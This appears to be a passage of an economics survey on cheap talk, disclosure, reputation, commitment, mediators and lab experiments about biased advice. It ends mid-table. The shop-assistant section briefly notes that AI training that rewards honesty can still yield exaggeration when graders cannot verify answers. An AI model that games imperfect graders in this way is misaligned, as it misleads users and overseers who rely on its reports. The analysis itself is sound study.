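Other authors allow the adviser's preferences to depend on the state, but they need stronger conditions elsewhere. The argument also assumes that disclosure is free, that the listener knows the adviser has the evidence, and that the listener notices when it is missing.

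Bad news can stay hidden when any of these last assumptions fails. Suppose showing the test report costs the seller 0.1, and the seller's payoff is the buyer's estimate minus this cost. A seller with a laptop of quality 0.2 would get 0.1 by showing the report. Staying silent would also give 0.1, because the buyer would estimate the laptop's quality as the average below 0.2. All sellers with laptops below 0.2 therefore stay silent. Robert Verrecchia studied costly disclosure of this kind in 1983.

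If disclosure is free but one seller in ten has no report, a silent seller may have nothing to disclose. The buyer's estimate after silence is then 0.24, and sellers with worse laptops stay silent because the buyer can't tell them from sellers without a report. If half of all sellers have no report, the estimate rises to 0.41. Ronald Dye analyzed this problem in 1985.

The third assumption is that the listener pays attention to what the speaker leaves out. In *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, Milgrom (2008) imagines a furnace salesman whose chart favors one model. A buyer who asks what the salesman has left out is using the unraveling argument, but one who just studies the chart may learn only what suits the salesman.

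### Evidence about part of the state

Proof often covers only part of what the decision-maker needs to know. In an example from Wu, a worker applying to a firm is unskilled with probability 1/2, a financial analyst with probability 1/4 or an accountant with probability 1/4. A degree proves that the worker is skilled, but not in which field. The worker gets 2 from a finance job, 1 from an accounting job and 0 from rejection. The firm gains 1 from a correct match and loses 2 from a wrong one.

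A degree alone does not get a worker hired, because the firm would guess the worker's field wrong half the time. Talk alone does not work either, because unskilled workers can make the same claims. But a worker with a degree can also make a credible request for a job. Financial analysts always ask for finance, while accountants ask for finance half the time and accounting half the time. A request for finance therefore comes from a financial analyst two times in three, which leaves the firm indifferent, and it accepts half of these requests. It accepts every request for accounting. Both requests give a skilled worker an expected payoff of 1, so accountants are willing to mix them.

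Evidence keeps out the unskilled, and cheap talk conveys some of the remaining information. The usual limits on cheap talk still apply to whatever nobody can prove, and the firm profits only from accountants who disclose their profession.

### What someone has to observe

A flat penalty of *b*² makes the assistant report the exact truth only if an inspector can detect very small lies. If the inspector overlooks exaggerations of up to 0.02, the assistant adds 0.02 to nearly every figure. A rational customer can subtract the 0.02, but a credulous one believes the inflated figure.

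Inspectors also condemn some true statements, so deterrence depends on the difference between the chance of a fine after a lie and the chance after a true statement. Suppose an inspector detects 60% of lies but condemns 10% of true statements. With a bias of 0.1, the fine has to be at least 0.02, and at that minimum an honest assistant pays an average of 0.002 because of the inspector's errors. As the two rates approach each other, the required fine grows without limit.

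In the laptop shop, an inspector could easily check a claim about memory or battery life, but would have more trouble establishing which model suited the customer best, because the customer takes home only one. A shop assistant who faces fines for false claims about specifications can describe them accurately and still exaggerate what the customer needs. The same problem arises when AI training rewards honest answers, whenever the grader cannot tell which answer was right.

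Disclosure leaves the checking to the listener, who must know that the evidence exists and be able to authenticate it. The fees in Krishna and Morgan's contract and an aversion to lying both work even if nobody but the adviser ever observes any part of the state.

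## Reputation and repeated advice

Even without fines or fees, lying can hurt an adviser that expects more customers, because customers who catch it lying can stop listening. Suppose the laptop assistant advises one customer after another, and everyone learns the true state after each purchase. Customers believe every figure until the assistant lies once, and then they ignore it for good.

A lie gains the assistant at most *b*², once. It loses *b*² per round when it is honest and *b*² + 1/12 when customers ignore it, so the lie costs it 1/12 in every later round. The weight of those losses depends on the discount factor δ, which is how much a payoff in the next round counts relative to the same payoff now. The later losses add up to δ/(1 − δ) times 1/12, so honesty is the better choice whenever

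δ ≥ 12*b*²/(1 + 12*b*²).

δ has to be at least 0.11 with a bias of 0.1, and at least 0.43 with a bias of 0.25, which is large enough to make one-off advice worthless. For any bias, the condition holds if the assistant is patient enough.

Ignoring the assistant forever also hurts the customers, who may prefer to go back to the best advice available in a single exchange. Because this is a milder threat than ignoring the assistant, it requires more patience.

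| Bias | Smallest δ if a lie ends all communication | Smallest δ if a lie leads back to the best one-off advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The calculation assumes that customers always find out the state. If they find it out only once in fifty rounds, an assistant with a bias of 0.1 needs a δ of 0.86 under the harsher threat.

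It also assumes constant stakes. At δ = 0.9, future customers' trust is worth 0.75 to the assistant, so the assistant gains by lying if one decision matters more than 75 times as much as usual. A company asking which laptop to buy for a thousand employees therefore has more reason to be wary than a student buying one.

Finally, a known last round can destroy honesty altogether, whereas a constant chance that each round is the last only lowers δ. With a bias of 0.25 or more, the assistant is useless in the last round whatever it did before. It therefore has nothing to lose by lying in the round before that, and the same argument applies back to the first round. With a bias of 0.1, the last customer can still get two-cell advice, and the assistant would lose 0.0525 if that customer ignored it as punishment for an earlier lie. This exceeds the 0.01 that the assistant can gain by lying, so a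 fairly patient assistant tells the exact truth in every round but the last. A seller can escape all these punishments if it can relaunch a discredited assistant under a new name.

### Trust that an adviser builds up to exploit

Customers in that example know what the assistant wants. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studies an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser becomes credible by giving accurate and valuable information, and in some situations can then benefit from exploiting that reputation.

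In a two-round example, an analyst knows whether a stock will rise or fall, which are equally likely. The client believes there is an 80% chance that the analyst is a friend, who always tells the truth, and a 20% chance that the analyst is an enemy, who gains whatever the client loses. The client chooses a number between 0 (certain of a fall) and 1 (certain of a rise) and loses the squared error times the stakes, which are 1 in the first round and 3 in the second.

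In equilibrium an enemy tells the truth in the first round. Lying to a client who fully trusted it would gain it 1, but the client would then ignore it and choose 0.5 in the second round, for another 0.75 and a total of 1.75. If it tells the truth first, the client still thinks there is an 80% chance it is a friend. A false report in the second round then moves the client 0.8 of the way to the wrong answer, and the enemy gains 3 × 0.64, or 1.92.

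When the stakes in the first round are low enough relative to the second, friends and enemies behave identically in the first round, so good advice there is no evidence of friendship. With equal stakes, the enemy lies in the first round about 83% of the time, and it always lies there if the first round's stakes are at least 1.25 times the second's. A record of good advice is therefore the weakest evidence of friendship when the decisions were minor.

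In this example, one false report proves that the adviser is an enemy. Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, consider insiders whose information is unreliable, so a lie can pass for an honest mistake. They find that opportunistic insiders can manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever fully finding them out.

Suppose an honest analyst is right 75% of the time, and a dishonest one with equally good information reverses one report in five. The dishonest analyst is right 65% of the time. After one wrong prediction, a client who was 80% sure the analyst was honest is still 74% sure. If the analyst is dishonest, the client's confidence in the analyst's honesty takes more than fifty predictions on average to fall from 80% to 50%.

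Benabou and Laroque conclude that restrictions on trading by insiders may be necessary where truthfulness is hard to verify. Such restrictions remove insiders' stake in misleading people, so they don't depend on detecting lies.

### An honest adviser that hides the truth

The desire for a good reputation can also lead an unbiased adviser to advise dishonestly. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, describes a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad remedy for racism. If she says so, the policymaker will think it more likely that she is racist and discount her advice on other matters. She may therefore recommend a policy she believes is wrong, even if she cares only about good policy.

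His model has two rounds and fits the laptop shop if there are just two laptops, a cheap one and an expensive one, each equally likely to suit the customer. The assistant's judgment of which one suits is right 75% of the time. The customer thinks the assistant is equally likely to be unbiased and share the customer's preferences, or to work for commission and always want the customer to buy the expensive laptop. After each purchase, the customer learns which laptop was right.

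If the unbiased assistant is honest and the commission-driven one always says "expensive", then an assistant who says "cheap" must be unbiased. Saying "expensive" lowers the customer's trust from 50% to 20% if the advice turns out wrong, and to 43% if it turns out right. Trust falls even when the advice is right because the commission-driven assistant says "expensive" more often.

When an unbiased assistant judges the expensive laptop to be the right one, saying "cheap" raises the customer's expected loss on this purchase by 0.22. But it also makes the customer trust the assistant fully next time, which lowers the expected loss on a second purchase of equal importance by 0.019. The assistant therefore says "cheap" if the second purchase matters more than about twelve times as much as the first.

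Morris proves that the first round conveys no information at all if the second decision is important enough relative to the first. As the unbiased assistant says "cheap" more often regardless of its judgment, the customer learns less from the word and it affects the purchase less, so saying it falsely does less harm in the first round. Meanwhile, saying "expensive" damages an assistant's reputation more, and the commission-driven assistant also loses interest in saying it.

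In his model, reputation can still restrain the biased adviser and help the decision-maker learn whether the adviser is biased. When the first decision is at least as important as the second, an equilibrium exists in which the unbiased adviser is honest, and the decision-maker gains from keeping track of reputation.

The perverse result depends on the customer suspecting a bias in one fixed direction. If the suspected adviser instead wants the opposite of whatever is right, as in the analyst example, an honest report doesn't make an adviser look biased. If advisers are perfectly informed, the customer can treat any wrong report as proof of bias, which makes truth-telling an equilibrium for both kinds of adviser if they care enough about the second decision.

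Morris mentions another exception, an adviser who likes telling the truth for its own sake. Such an adviser dislikes falsely saying "cheap" even when the customer ignores the advice, so the unraveling described above is less likely. A preference for honesty therefore helps keep advice informative in a case where sharing the customer's preferences over outcomes does not.

### Advisers who want to look competent

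Many experts have no stake in the decision but want a reputation for knowing their subject. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) model an expert whose report an evaluator later compares with what happened. Such an expert may misreport what they see in order to appear well informed.

Suppose everyone thinks a stock has an 80% chance of rising, and an analyst whose information is right 75% of the time sees a sign that it will fall. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a rise is still 57%. If the evaluator takes the report at face value and rewards correct predictions, the analyst does better by predicting a rise. An analyst who sees a sign of a rise also predicts a rise, so the listener learns nothing. In this two-outcome case, honest reporting is an equilibrium only if the expert's average accuracy is at least as high as the prior probability of the more likely outcome.

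When reports are on a continuous scale, even a well-informed expert won't report exactly what they found. Suppose everyone initially estimates a company's profits at 100, and a forecaster's private research, which deserves equal weight, points to 120. The forecaster's best guess is then 110. If the evaluator expects to hear the raw research figure, the forecaster prefers to claim that the research pointed to 110, because a figure far from the eventual profits would look like poor research. A listener who believes this claim averages 110 with 100 and arrives at 105 instead of 110.

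Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that honesty is impossible for almost any combination of prior beliefs and career concerns, provided that the expert's information varies continuously and reveals something about the expert's ability. Unlike in Crawford and Sobel's model, the expert and the listener have no conflict over the decision. The expert shades reports towards what the listener already expects in order to look accurate.

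The expert can still convey some information coarsely. In the profits example, if both the prior and the research errors are normally distributed, the forecaster can credibly say whether its research points above or below 100. This removes about 32% of the listener's expected squared error, whereas learning the exact figure would remove 50%. In an earlier version, *Professional Advice* (1999), Ottaviani and Sørensen found that the expert could convey only the direction of its information, not its strength, and that the market was therefore slow to learn who was competent.

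Experts who know their own ability want to exaggerate if the evaluator expects them to report their best guess instead of their raw information, because better experts tend to hold more extreme views. Competition between experts does not change the incentives in the 2006 model as long as their errors are independent. Smirnov and Starkov find that when experts can also choose when to speak, any prediction lowers an expert's reputation in the short run, while silence gradually improves it.

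### Noisy reviews and coarse ratings

Imperfect feedback may hurt an adviser even when it has a long future and its customers know its motives. Best and Quigley (2017), in *Persuasion for the Long Run*, consider an online seller whose products are high quality a third of the time. Each new customer buys only if the product is at least 50% likely to be high quality. A sale is worth 1 to the seller, and each customer leaves a public review that is correct with probability *p*.

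Suppose the seller recommends only good products. To keep it honest, customers must respond to a bad review by ignoring the seller for long enough to cost it 1/*p*. A seller that recommends a bad product gets a bad review with probability *p*, so its expected punishment is 1, which cancels the profit from the sale. But an honest seller also gets undeserved bad reviews, and its average payoff is

(2*p* − 1)/(3*p*).

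The honest seller's profit is 0.33 if reviews are always right and 0.22 if they are right 75% of the time. The one-third loss comes from undeserved punishment, during which customers also go without useful advice.

Customers can't avoid this by judging the seller on hundreds of reviews if everyone sees the full history. A seller with an excellent record would have little to lose by recommending a few bad products, and the next customer would see this and stop believing the seller. Each customer follows advice only if the seller would lose enough by lying to that customer.

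Best and Quigley's solution is to show customers less information. A platform gives the seller a good rating for a long run of sales, then counts the bad reviews. If there are too many, the rating turns bad for a fixed period, during which customers ignore the seller. Customers see only the current rating and don't know when the next count is due. They can't tell when the seller could lie without losing its good rating, so they respond to the seller's average honesty. If the seller is patient and the run of sales is long enough, an honest seller almost never gets a bad rating.

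This avoids wasteful punishment but doesn't guarantee good advice. In the version published in 2024, Best and Quigley show that coarse summaries can support any pattern of communication that the seller prefers to one-shot cheap talk. In the example, one such pattern is to recommend every good product and half of the bad ones. Half of all recommendations are then wrong, and customers gain nothing on average from following them. A platform that cares about customers has to set a stricter test than the seller would choose.

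Best and Quigley compare their mechanism with a 2002 rule that made US brokerages publish the overall distribution of their recommendations. The share of "buy" recommendations fell from 60% to 42%, and share prices responded more strongly to them. This fits the model, but regulators tightened other rules on analysts' conflicts of interest at about the same time, so publishing the distribution may not be the main cause.

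### Checking frequencies instead of facts

A long relationship can limit how much an adviser distorts its reports, even if nobody checks individual reports against the truth. Suppose the laptop assistant advises a large company's employees for years. The company knows that the employees' needs are spread evenly over the scale, so it requires the assistant's recommendations to be spread evenly too. An assistant with a constant bias would like to move everyone up the scale, but the quota allows it to move one employee up only by moving another down.

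The assistant then does best by matching higher recommendations to greater needs, for the same reason that an adviser with any constant bias could credibly rank several laptops. A small error remains because the needs of the employees who turn up never match the quota exactly. The quota also works only if the company is right about the distribution of needs. If the staff change and need more powerful machines, the assistant can't tell the company.

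Margaria and Smolin (2018), in *Dynamic communication with biased senders*, study advisers who repeatedly advise a single decision-maker and whose preferences do not depend on the state, like those of a salesperson who always wants a sale. They prove that if all players are patient enough, there are equilibria in which the decision-maker is perfectly informed in almost every period, even where a single exchange would convey nothing. The state must change randomly over time, eventually taking every possible value without following a fixed cycle. The result therefore doesn't cover one-time decisions or facts that never change.

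## Commitment, mediators and noisy channels

Fines, fees and reputation all change what an adviser gains or loses from its reports. A decision-maker can also change the procedure without changing those payoffs, for example by fixing the reporting rule in advance, passing messages through a third party or limiting what the adviser knows.

### Binding the adviser in advance

If the laptop assistant could bind itself to a reporting rule before meeting the customer, and the customer knew the rule, then in the standard example the assistant would choose to reveal everything, however large its bias. This is because, as in cheap talk, its expected loss equals the customer's plus *b*² under any rule, and full revelation reduces the customer's loss to zero.

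At a bias of 0.1, commitment reduces the assistant's loss from 0.041 to 0.01 and the customer's from 0.031 to zero. But the assistant would still prefer to report 0.50 after seeing a state of 0.40, so the commitment has to be enforced.

With other payoffs, commitment can serve the adviser at the listener's expense. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction regardless of guilt. The judge initially thinks guilt is 30% likely and convicts if it is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run and must report the result. A perfectly accurate investigation would lead to the conviction of 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does better with one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. An incriminating result then makes guilt exactly 50% likely, so the judge convicts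 60% of defendants. Although the judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, only 70% of the verdicts are correct, the same as if the judge acquitted everyone.

A seller who only wants a sale can do the same. Suppose a new laptop is worth ω to the customer, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and keeping the old one is worth 0.7. In cheap talk, the seller would always say "buy", and the customer would ignore it. If the seller could commit to full revelation, it would make a sale 30% of the time. But if it commits to saying "buy" whenever ω is above 0.4, the laptops it recommends are worth 0.7 on average, just enough for the customer to buy, and it makes a sale 60% of the time. The customer gains nothing on average from this advice, but would gain 0.045 from full revelation.

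Kamenica and Gentzkow show that under commitment, closer preferences can make the adviser's chosen rule either more or less informative. If the old laptop is worth only 0.6, for example, the customer is keener to buy, which brings their preferences closer to the seller's. The seller can then recommend every laptop above 0.2, and the customer learns less than before.

They also work out a case with squared losses in which the adviser's ideal action is αω + (1 − α)ω\*, where ω\* is a fixed policy above the top of the scale. The adviser's disclosure rule affects its loss only through (1 − 2α) times the average of *a*². The adviser therefore commits to full revelation if α is above ½ and to silence if α is below ½. How extreme ω\* is makes no difference, so a committed adviser's honesty depends on how strongly its wishes respond to the facts rather than on the size of the disagreement.

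Kamenica and Gentzkow list several settings where commitment is plausible. US law requires prosecutors to disclose evidence that favors the accused, medical journals require researchers to register trials before enrolling patients, and schools set their grading policies in advance. The adviser may even be free to hide results if it can prove the claims it makes and the listener knows what investigation it ran, because the listener then treats silence as bad news, as in the earlier argument about disclosure. A developer that trains an AI model to follow a published rule might be in a similar position if outsiders can verify that the model follows it.

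### A channel that loses messages

A weaker arrangement fixes only the channel in advance and leaves the adviser free to send any message. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) show that a channel that sometimes garbles messages can convey more information than a perfect one. They trace the idea to Roger Myerson, who in 1991 described a sender whose carrier pigeon arrives only half the time.

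At a bias of 0.25, direct talk conveys no information. Suppose instead that the assistant can send the word "high" or send nothing, and the channel loses one message in ten. In equilibrium, the assistant sends "high" in states above 1/6. A customer who receives it chooses 0.583, the midpoint of those states. A customer who receives nothing can't tell whether the state is low or the message was lost, and chooses 0.25. When the state is exactly 1/6, the assistant wants 0.417, halfway between the two actions, so it has no reason to lie. The customer's expected loss falls from 0.083 to 0.0625.

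Without the noise, a customer who heard nothing would choose 0.083, and the assistant would then say "high" in every state above 0.083 instead of above 1/6. Each time the customer adjusted to the new boundary, the assistant would halve it again, until "high" conveyed nothing. Because a message might be lost, the customer responds to silence with a higher choice, closer to what the assistant wants, so the assistant gains less from exaggerating.

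Blume and colleagues consider a smaller bias of 0.1 and a channel that garbles one message in 126. The noise lets the assistant report three cells instead of two, with boundaries at 0.04 and 0.32. The finer report alone would lower the customer's loss from 0.0308 to 0.0280. The garbled messages add 0.0004, and the customer's inability to recognize them adds another 0.0015, for a total loss of 0.0300. This is less than 3% below the loss without noise, and no other amount of noise reduces it further.

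The result depends on how the players use the available messages. In this example the assistant uses almost all of them for the lowest cell and one for each of the two higher cells. A garbled message therefore nearly always looks like a low report, and the customer can trust the two higher reports completely.

Blume and colleagues prove that a small amount of noise helps at almost every bias below ½. The exceptions are biases of the form 1/(2n²) for whole numbers n ≥ 2 (1/8, 1/18, 1/32 and so on), where no channel can improve on direct talk. For biases from ¼ to ½, any amount of noise allows some communication.

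The noise may be hard to maintain. A customer who hears nothing has good reason to ask again, and if the assistant can repeat its message, the customer can no longer attribute silence to a lost message, so the benefit of noise disappears. A delivery receipt would have the same effect.

### What a neutral go-between can achieve

Instead of relying on a faulty channel, the two sides could use a mediator, who hears the adviser privately and then recommends an action. The decision-maker is free to ignore the recommendation. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, find the best that any mediator can do in the standard example. For biases up to ½, the decision-maker's loss cannot be lower than

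*b*(1 − *b*)/3.

Their equations imply a more general formula. Whatever the procedure, if the decision-maker stays free to choose, its expected loss is

[*b*(1 − *b*) + *L*₀]/3,

where *L*₀ is the adviser's loss when the state is 0. The best mediator makes *L*₀ zero by ensuring that an adviser who sees the lowest state always gets its ideal action, *b*. In direct talk at a bias of 0.04, the lowest message leads to an action of 0.005. *L*₀ is then 0.035², or 0.0012, and the formula gives the familiar loss of 0.0132.

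At a bias of 0.04, a mediator lowers the receiver's loss only from 0.0132 to 0.0128, or 3%. At a bias of 0.08, the loss falls from 0.0263 to 0.0245, or 7%. The gains are small because the lowest action in the best direct-talk equilibrium is between 0 and 2*b*. *L*₀, the sender's loss in the lowest state, is then at most *b*², so a mediator can never reduce the receiver's loss by more than *b*²/3. A mediator helps most at a bias of 0.25, where it removes a quarter of the loss, and doesn't help at all when the bias is above ½.

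A mediator must act partly at random to add anything, because the adviser could relay or withhold information without help. The noisy channels above are optimal mediators when they have the right amount of noise. At a bias of 0.1, such a mediator would recommend 0.10 with probability 1/126 whatever the adviser reported, and would otherwise recommend 0.10, 0.18 or 0.66 depending on the reported cell.

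When the bias is at most 1/8, Krishna and Morgan show how the two sides can do equally well without a mediator by talking for longer. At a bias of 0.1, the assistant first says whether the state is below or above 0.2. If it is below, the customer chooses 0.1. If it is above, they run a lottery that neither side controls, for instance by naming numbers simultaneously and using the sum. With probability 4/9, the conversation ends and the customer chooses 0.6. Otherwise, the assistant says whether the state is below or above 0.4, and the customer chooses 0.3 or 0.7. An assistant that sees a state just below 0.2 would like an action of 0.3, but claiming that the state is above 0.2 would risk an action of 0.6, so it tells the truth. The customer's expected loss is 0.03, the same as with the best mediator. Goltsman and colleagues prove that for biases between 1/8 and ½, no conversation of limited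 length does as well as a mediator.

A decision-maker who can commit to obeying a rule can do much better. Goltsman and colleagues show that the best such rule lets the adviser choose any action up to a cap of 1 − *b*. With a bias of 0.1, the assistant may pick any laptop up to 0.9. The customer's loss is then 0.0087, slightly less than the 0.01 from letting the assistant choose freely and far less than the 0.03 that a mediator can achieve.

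### Advisers who know less

An adviser who knows the exact state and has a bias of 0.1 can't credibly report which fifth of the scale contains it, because in states just below a boundary the adviser would claim the next fifth up. But an adviser who knows only which fifth contains the state can't tell when the state is just below a boundary. Its best estimate is always the midpoint of that fifth, and neighboring midpoints are 0.2 apart. As in the case of separate states, it tells the truth if its bias is no more than half that gap, or 0.1.

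An adviser who knows only which of *K* equal cells contains the state reports that cell honestly if *b* ≤ 1/(2*K*), and the decision-maker's loss is then 1/(12*K*²). When 1/(2*b*) is a whole number, setting *K* to that number gives a loss of *b*²/3, a third of the loss from delegating to a fully informed adviser. Ivanov (2010), in *Informational control and organizational design*, shows that restricting the adviser's information in this way reverses Dessein's result that delegation beats communication when preferences are close.

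| Bias | Direct talk, fully informed adviser | Best mediator | Adviser chooses, up to the cap | Direct talk, adviser who knows only the cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.0132 | 0.0128 | 0.0015 | 0.0006 (12 cells) |
| 0.08 | 0.0263 | 0.0245 | 0.0057 | 0.0023 (6 cells) |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 | 0.0208 (2 cells) |

The improvement is large, but somebody has to enforce the restriction. A shop could let its assistant ask only a few questions that sort customers into five types. If the assistant inferred more from the rest of the conversation, it could again detect when a customer was close to the boundary between two types, and its reports would become less reliable.

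A decision-maker who controls how the adviser gets its information can do better still. According to Ivanov and Sam's *Cheap talk with private signal structures*, a decision-maker can learn the exact state, whatever the adviser's bias, by secretly randomizing between two perfectly informative sources. In a simple version, the adviser reads a gauge that shows ω or 1 − ω with equal probability, and only the decision-maker knows which. If the adviser adds *d* to the reading, the action rises by *d* in the first case and falls by *d* in the second. Its expected loss is *b*² + *d*², so it does best to report the reading exactly. Blinding in medical trials is similar, in that a technician who doesn't know which samples came from treated patients can't tilt the results in the drug's favor. The method fails if the adviser has some other way to tell whether the gauge shows ω or 1 − ω.

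### Advisers who choose what to learn

In the models so far, someone else decides what the adviser knows, but many advisers do their own research and pay for it. In *Communication with endogenous information acquisition*, Pei (2015) assumes that the decision-maker can't see what the adviser has investigated, and that less detailed research always costs less. In equilibrium, an adviser who doesn't choose their research at random passes on everything they find. If they were going to send the same message after two different findings, they could save money by doing research that doesn't distinguish between them.

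A decision-maker can still be poorly informed when the adviser withholds nothing. The conflict of interest limits what the adviser can credibly say, and the adviser avoids learning what it couldn't use. Finding that an adviser withheld nothing therefore doesn't show that its bias was harmless.

Pei also finds that expensive research can make an upward-biased adviser more precise about high states than about low ones, the opposite of Crawford and Sobel's pattern. In his main example, even splits of the scale cost more than uneven ones. At a bias of 0.1 and a high enough cost, the adviser might learn only whether the state is above 0.79. It would like to lower that boundary to get the higher action more often, but a more even split would cost too much. The reversal is less plausible as a prediction because it occurs only when the adviser spends more on research than it gains compared with babbling.

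An adviser behaves differently if the decision-maker can see what the adviser studies. Deimen and Szalay (2018), in *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, consider an adviser whose ideal action is correlated with the decision-maker's but not identical to it. Without news, both would keep the status quo. The adviser can learn about either ideal action at no cost, and the decision-maker sees how precise each investigation is but not its results.

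If the decision-maker delegates, the expert learns its own ideal action exactly and takes it. If the expert can only give advice, the decision-maker would discount a recommendation based on that research. When extreme disagreements are likely enough, this discounting would hurt the expert so much that it prefers to study the decision-maker's ideal action thoroughly and stay partly ignorant of its own. The decision-maker can then follow the recommendation without adjusting it, and its expected squared error is half what it would be under delegation.

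Deimen and Szalay have in mind an in-house consultant whose requests for files are visible to the firm. If the expert could do the research in secret, they would have no reason to avoid learning their own ideal action, and the decision-maker would go back to discounting the expert's advice.

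## How people give and take biased advice

The theory assumes that advisers care only about their payoffs and that both sides reason correctly. Economists have tested it mainly on students who play the game on computers for money. Advice usually gets less informative as the bias grows, as Crawford and Sobel predicted. But advisers reveal more than they would in even the most informative equilibrium, and decision-makers believe them too readily. Economists call this over-communication.

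### Testing the link between bias and information

Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji (1995) ran the first direct test in *An experimental study of strategic information transmission*. The experiment had four states and four actions, and the adviser could name one state or a range of neighboring ones. Groups of four advisers and four decision-makers played twelve rounds with changing partners. As the bias increased, messages became less informative about the state and actions matched it less often, although this decline in matches was weak between neighboring levels of bias.

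Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, point out a weakness in this design. A decision-maker who learned nothing would be equally happy with actions 2 and 3, so someone who chose 2 after hearing "2" might be trusting the adviser or ignoring the advice.

In their own experiment, the state was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and the action could be any whole number from 1 to 9. Each player could earn up to 110 points, and earned fewer the further the action was from their own ideal. The players, mostly UCLA undergraduates, were randomly assigned roles and never played with the same partner twice. Both players saw the true state after every round.

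The table compares the results with the most informative equilibrium. A correlation of 1 means two variables move together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| Bias | State and message: predicted, actual | Message and action: predicted, actual | State and action: predicted, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00, 0.92 | 1.00, 0.97 | 1.00, 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75, 0.90 | 0.87, 0.92 | 0.87, 0.83 |
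| 2 | 0.50, 0.73 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.71, 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.00, 0.39 | 0.00, 0.54 | 0.00, 0.21 |

The correlations between state and message, message and action, and state and action all fall as the bias grows. At a bias of 0.5, telling the exact truth is an equilibrium, so people can only fall short of the prediction. At higher biases, messages track the state and actions track messages more closely than predicted. But the correlation between state and action, the one that matters to the decision-maker, is higher than predicted only at a bias of 4.

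The pattern persisted beyond the early rounds, so early confusion alone does not explain it. In a 31-round session with a bias of 4, the correlation between state and message was 0.24 in the first five rounds and 0.34 in the last six. The pattern also held when the adviser's information was sometimes wrong, which suggests that listeners were not simply deferring to an expert.

### Informative advice that hurts the listener

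At a bias of 4, listeners earned 65.8 points on average, less than the 71.6 they could have expected by ignoring the advice and choosing 5 every time. Advisers earned 36.9 points, more than the 29.5 that theory predicts.

The messages contained information. Advisers said "9" in 332 of 580 rounds, and the state averaged 6.0 in those rounds. It averaged 3.3 when they said "5", because many advisers who saw a 1 added the bias of 4. But listeners did not discount the messages enough, choosing 6.6 on average after "9" and 4.3 after "5". Cai and Wang calculate that a listener in the 31-round session would have earned 76.6 points by responding optimally to how advisers actually behaved, and 58.2 by believing every message.

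Extra communication can also help both sides. *Strategic Information Transmission: A Survey of Experiments and Theoretical Foundations* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017) describes a bargaining experiment in which buyers and sellers who could talk beforehand did better together than the theoretical maximum. In another experiment, sellers who knew an asset's quality could make claims about it to potential buyers. There was more trade than without communication, but mainly because gullible buyers bid too much.

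### How general the pattern is

Blume, Lai and Lim find over-communication in all the experiments with one adviser and one decision-maker except *Can there be a market for cheap-talk information?*. In that experiment, participants could acquire information and pass it on before trading. Some were less honest than their payoffs gave them reason to be, giving poor information even when this did not earn them more money, and the market for information collapsed. Those who gave deceptive or empty reports tended to show envious or antisocial traits in a separate game.

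The effect of experience varies between designs. Blume, Lai and Lim describe a forty-round game in which advisers at first sometimes recommended what was best for the listener, but almost none still did by the end. Listeners still followed many of the recommendations, including some that were good only for the adviser. Players in this game saw statistics on what all advisers had done, whereas those in Cai and Wang's experiment saw only their own games.

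In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, Minozzi and Woon (2016) had two advisers with private biases report on a state, which was a whole number from −100 to 100. Exaggeration grew over time and communication broke down. Listeners did quite well by averaging the two reports, which makes sense if the advisers exaggerate in opposite directions.

### Dislike of lying

Advisers might reveal too much because they dislike lying, which Kartik's model represents as a cost. In *Deception*, Uri Gneezy (2005) measured this motive with a simpler game. An adviser knew what two options would pay and told a listener, truthfully or not, which one would pay the listener more. Because the listener never learned the payoffs, they had little basis for discounting the message.

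In Gneezy's experiment, 36% of advisers lied when a successful lie would gain them $1 and cost the listener $1. The share was 17% when the lie would gain them $1 and cost the listener $10, and 52% when both amounts were $10. Some of the honest advisers may have been generous, so Gneezy also let other participants choose between the options directly. In the same three cases, 66%, 42% and 90% of them took the selfish option, so many people will take money from a stranger but won't lie to get it.

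Sjaak Hurkens and Navin Kartik (2009) conclude in *Would I Lie to You?* that the data are consistent with two kinds of people, those who never lie and those who lie whenever they prefer the result. This reading is simpler than the one the figures seem to support, that people weigh the harm a lie does. If the selfish choices show how many advisers wanted the outcome a lie would bring, about 55%, 40% and 58% of those advisers lied.

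Other experiments remove the listener. A participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and earns more for a higher report. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond, 2019) pooled 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Poor strategic reasoning can't explain this, since there is nobody to outwit and the most profitable report is obvious.

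Abeler and colleagues conclude that people want both to be honest and to look honest. Wanting to look honest is closer to a concern for reputation than to a preference for honesty, and it may weaken when no one could detect a lie.

A dislike of lying also doesn't guarantee informative advice. In a public-goods experiment by Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters, which Blume, Lai and Lim describe, an informed leader had a reason to hide that the state was intermediate rather than high. Leaders who could send only precise messages often lied that it was high, while those who could also send vague messages preferred to do so. Leaders still said "high" when the state was high, so a vague message revealed that it was intermediate, but followers didn't notice this.

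### Limited reasoning

Honest advice could also come from people who don't think far enough ahead about the other side's response. Level-*k* models classify people by how many steps ahead they think. A level-0 adviser tells the truth and a level-0 listener believes it. A level-1 adviser exploits a level-0 listener, a level-1 listener corrects for a level-1 adviser, and so on.

The long session had 32 players and a bias of 4 throughout. Cai and Wang assigned a player to a level if more than 60% of the player's choices matched it, allowing for small errors.

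| Type | What the adviser says in states 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | What the listener chooses after hearing 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | Advisers | Listeners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
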